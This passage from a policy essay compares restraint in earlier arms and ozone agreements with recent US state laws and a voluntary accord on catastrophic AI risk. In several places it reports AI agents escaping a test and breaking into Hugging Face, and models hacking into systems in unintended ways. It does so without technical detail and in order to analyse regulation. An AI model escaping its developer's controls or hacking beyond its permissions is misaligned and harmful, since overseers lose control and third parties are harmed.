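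They hope that anger about chatbots will instead lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection. All of these would also help against larger dangers. They offer environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda, as an analogy rather than a prediction.

Some evidence from 2026 fits their hope. Hawley chaired the hearing at which Garcia and Raine's father testified and, a year later, the hearing on rogue agents. Bonta took up the risks to children in 2025 and sued over the break-in in 2026. The eight states put both subjects into the same lawsuits. Officials who start with chatbot deaths may therefore move on to the control of AI systems. But these officials may be inclined to pursue technology companies over any problem, and might have taken up the break-in even without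 the deaths.

Finally, people may dispute the harm or what it means. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and argued that he had been at risk before he used it. That dispute matters more to the Raines' case than to legislators, who can require chatbots to refer users to a crisis service without proving what caused one death.

The basic facts of the break-in are not in dispute, but people disagree about its lesson. OpenAI called it a serious incident, even as it dismissed the nonprofit's lawsuit as "completely without merit". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies, not that AI went rogue. An AI company can benefit from talk of how powerful its models are, so her suspicion is reasonable. But it's hard to see how OpenAI gained from a disclosure that was followed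 by a subpoena and several lawsuits. Her warning about remedies may be more useful, because if the main fault was a badly secured test, rules on how companies run tests could help more than a power to switch models off.

European officials also face a legal dispute over whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape from a test. Both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, while outside lawyers doubt that the law covers them. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could be unable to act on an incident even if everyone agreed it was dangerous.

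These disputes are harder to settle when the company holds most of the evidence. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and engaged constructively with his office. Without the full record, outsiders can't tell whether the July break-in was an unusual failure or the most visible of many.

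## Restraint through rules rather than feeling

When OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, three American states already had laws about catastrophes that AI might cause. No such catastrophe had happened, and few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. So governments sometimes act without the strong public demand that the pessimistic argument treats as necessary. That argument draws on Slovic's work on numbing, but Slovic also came to think that protection against mass killing should not depend on what people feel.

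### Slovic's case for law

Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2010), in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, argue that because moral feeling fails in the face of genocide, the response must rely on moral argument and international law. Slovic's four co-authors are lawyers, and most of their proposals concern the rules and procedures of international bodies.

Slovic and colleagues want governments to commit themselves before the killing starts. The UN Security Council could authorize force in advance for any atrocity that reaches a certain scale, or states could sign a treaty inviting peacekeepers onto their own territory if genocide occurs there. In one example, ten deaths would automatically start a UN investigation, and a hundred would give the investigators more powers. Slovic and colleagues suggest setting such triggers where people's concern begins to drop off. The experiments on numbing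 don't show any such point, but a fixed number would still help because it would keep governments from spending weeks debating whether to begin.

They would also give more power to neighbouring countries, which they expect to be less numb than distant ones. For example, three-quarters of African states could impose sanctions on an African government even if most of the world's states did not agree. They admit that neighbours may also be less impartial.

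Other proposals try to make officials think or feel more. Page limits on reports to the UN Human Rights Council push authors towards statistics, so Slovic and colleagues want more room for photographs and personal stories. This proposal has held up worst, because it relies on the claim that an identified victim "has no peer" in eliciting compassion, which has since fared badly in replications. Slovic had already described a counterexample in a draft for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a law seminar at New York University. Brian Steidle, a former Marine, returned from Darfur with hundreds of explicit photographs and publicized them in a book, a film and testimony to Congress. He expected troops to be sent, but no serious movement for intervention emerged.

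The proposal to force deliberation looks more promising. Many countries require officials to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but let them approve it even if the study finds harm. Slovic and colleagues would similarly require states to respond to a genocide with a public plan that weighs the costs and benefits of different interventions, and to justify any failure to act at regular intervals. Careful thought didn't make Small and colleagues' participants more generous to large groups of victims, but officials writing such a plan would have to compare several options, including doing nothing, and comparing options side by side tends to make people more sensitive to numbers.

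Slovic and colleagues concede that the existing law, the Genocide Convention of 1948, "has not been effective". In the 2009 draft, Slovic went further and wrote that no one had ever invoked the Convention to prevent or halt a massacre. That is not quite right, because Bosnia used it in 1993 to get the International Court of Justice to order Yugoslavia to prevent genocide. The order did not prevent the massacre at Srebrenica two years later. In 2004 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, concluded that genocide had occurred in Darfur, but added that "no new action is dictated by this determination".

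Powell's statement is a problem for the diagnosis as well as the law, because he had read the evidence and reached the right conclusion. Numbing is therefore at most part of the reason the United States did so little. Slovic and colleagues hope that states will accept their reforms more readily because the reforms correct a failure of thought and don't challenge anyone's interests. But permanent members of the Security Council, who would have to agree to some of the reforms, blocked or weakened resolutions on Darfur.

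### Lasers that blind

Governments have occasionally agreed to limit a weapon before it did much harm. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which then did much of the persuading.

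The ICRC began by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to study how laser weapons worked and what they would do to the eye. At one meeting, the experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Most participants favoured a ban, but many governments remained indifferent to a problem that nobody had shown to be urgent.

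The ICRC then turned to imagery, publishing an eight-page brochure in September 1994 called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*. Its cover showed soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) recounts the ICRC's story of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. Vivid pictures and an individual victim therefore played a part, although the cover picture was of a different weapon's victims and the soldier never became widely known.

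Doswald-Beck gives more credit to two pieces of news from 1995. In a sales leaflet at an arms fair, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was also about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Officials who had expected such weapons in the distant future, if ever, now had a product to look at, which made the threat more available to them even though there had been no casualties.

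At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a ban outright. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. He reversed the policy on 1 September. The military stood to lose little from a ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin 1995) quotes a Pentagon official who said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. American soldiers would also have been among the victims if cheap blinding rifles had spread. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's rifle-mounted laser, an expected $250 million programme, and kept the lasers it valued for finding ranges and guiding weapons.

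Countries adopted the protocol in Vienna that October. When it came into force in 1998, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed in battle (press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). The case of the Gulf War soldier casts slight doubt on that claim, but Human Rights Watch believed in 1995 that no country had fielded such weapons in significant numbers.

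The same conference had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which had maimed huge numbers of civilians. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that campaigners and the ICRC had run international media campaigns against mines. Yet the delegates agreed only on lasers. Many armies relied on landmines, while few had a use for blinding lasers. Public feeling mattered later, when the campaign against mines led to a 1997 treaty banning them, though the United States, Russia and China didn't join. So restraint may need less public feeling when governments have little to give up.

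The protocol is also narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, but not their manufacture. It permits lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if a soldier is looking through it. Drollette (2014) reported that soldiers were still aiming lasers at eyes in combat, though the armed forces involved denied intending to blind anyone. It's hard to know how many people the protocol has saved from blindness, since armies might have lost interest in the weapons without the ban.

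### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured this loss or identified a victim. Many Americans still stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. The public was therefore willing to respond to an abstract warning, at least when it concerned a familiar disease and a product that was easy to replace.

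Most other uses of CFCs continued to grow. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. NASA's satellite maps showed the loss as a dark patch over the continent, and people began to call it a hole, which made the thinning of an invisible gas unusually easy to picture.

On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It is unclear whether the Antarctic ozone hole persuaded them. Scientists hadn't yet established its cause, and the expedition that tied it to chlorine announced its findings only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their deliberations. The political scientist Karen Litfin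 has argued that it influenced them anyway by making a precautionary agreement seem reasonable. They could both be right, since the delegates may have worried about the hole without discussing it.

The economics of the cuts were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost Americans about $21 billion by 2075 and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. These were statistical lives, valued by the kind of method that grew out of Schelling's essay. The cuts would have been worthwhile even if the estimated benefits had been a hundred times too high. The agency also thought the United States would gain more than $1 trillion by cutting alone, so the country could act without first trusting others to do the same.

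Industry also had reasons to cooperate. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986. It expected American regulation, and a treaty would impose similar rules on its European competitors. It could also hope to sell the substitutes.

In both cases, experts and officials were mainly responsible for the agreement, and the public was mostly a background influence. Pictures helped, but both agreements were reached without mass casualties occurring first. Those who had to accept the restraint also gave up little, so these cases are an uncertain guide to AI, where the most capable systems are the ones that companies and governments most want to build.

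### Laws for AI catastrophes

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all address disasters that haven't happened. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the other two states adopted almost the same words.

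The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, that meant roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
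| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.

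The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. It could satisfy much of the law by faithfully following a weak framework, and none of the three laws lets officials block a model because they think it is too dangerous. This arrangement is close to the deliberation that Slovic and colleagues wanted to require of governments. Illinois adds an outside auditor, but the auditor assesses whether the company has complied with the framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The law firm Akerman calls the Illinois measure "intentionally modest".

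The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face caused alarm on two continents but apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents had used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Still, all three states acted before the break-in and before the extinction warnings of September 2026. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* quotes the bill's sponsor, who wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance System* (2026). Legislators didn't need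 a disaster to vote for it, though they might have been less united on a law that could stop a company from releasing its best model.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, a provision that came after three signatories disclosed such incidents.

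The accord goes further than the California and New York laws by calling for outside audits, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps regulation, since the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law.

### Whether the rules will last

Rules that few voters care about are easy to weaken, and the history of these laws is some evidence of this. The New York legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. The compromise dropped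 the ban and, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), lowered the penalties.

California's SB 53 went through a similar process. Governor Newsom vetoed its predecessor in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that SB 53 once required audits from 2030, but the final version does not. A draft federal order would have encouraged developers to give the government 90 days of access to advanced models before release. The version Trump signed in June 2026 reduced this to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

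The lack of public demand did not necessarily cause the changes. Most voters already favoured regulation but few treated it as a priority, while companies had strong reasons to press for changes. Some revisions also made the laws stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50 in both states, and New York gained an office to oversee developers.

Enforcement is largely untested. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, so a fine alone would be a weak deterrent. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and a future attorney general might not want to. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

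The Montreal Protocol shows that a modest rule can become stronger. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases it already covers, without negotiating a new treaty. They agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs entirely and in 1992 to do it sooner. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and a fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Catching the violation depended on instruments that could detect it from outside, and nobody has an equivalent for dangerous work inside an AI company.

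The AI laws rely instead on what companies report, and they keep much of it from the public. Incident reports in all three states go to officials, who will publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed report could help an attacker and companies may be more candid in private. But it leaves the public with statistics rather than accounts of concrete events, like those that persuaded governments to take blinding lasers seriously.
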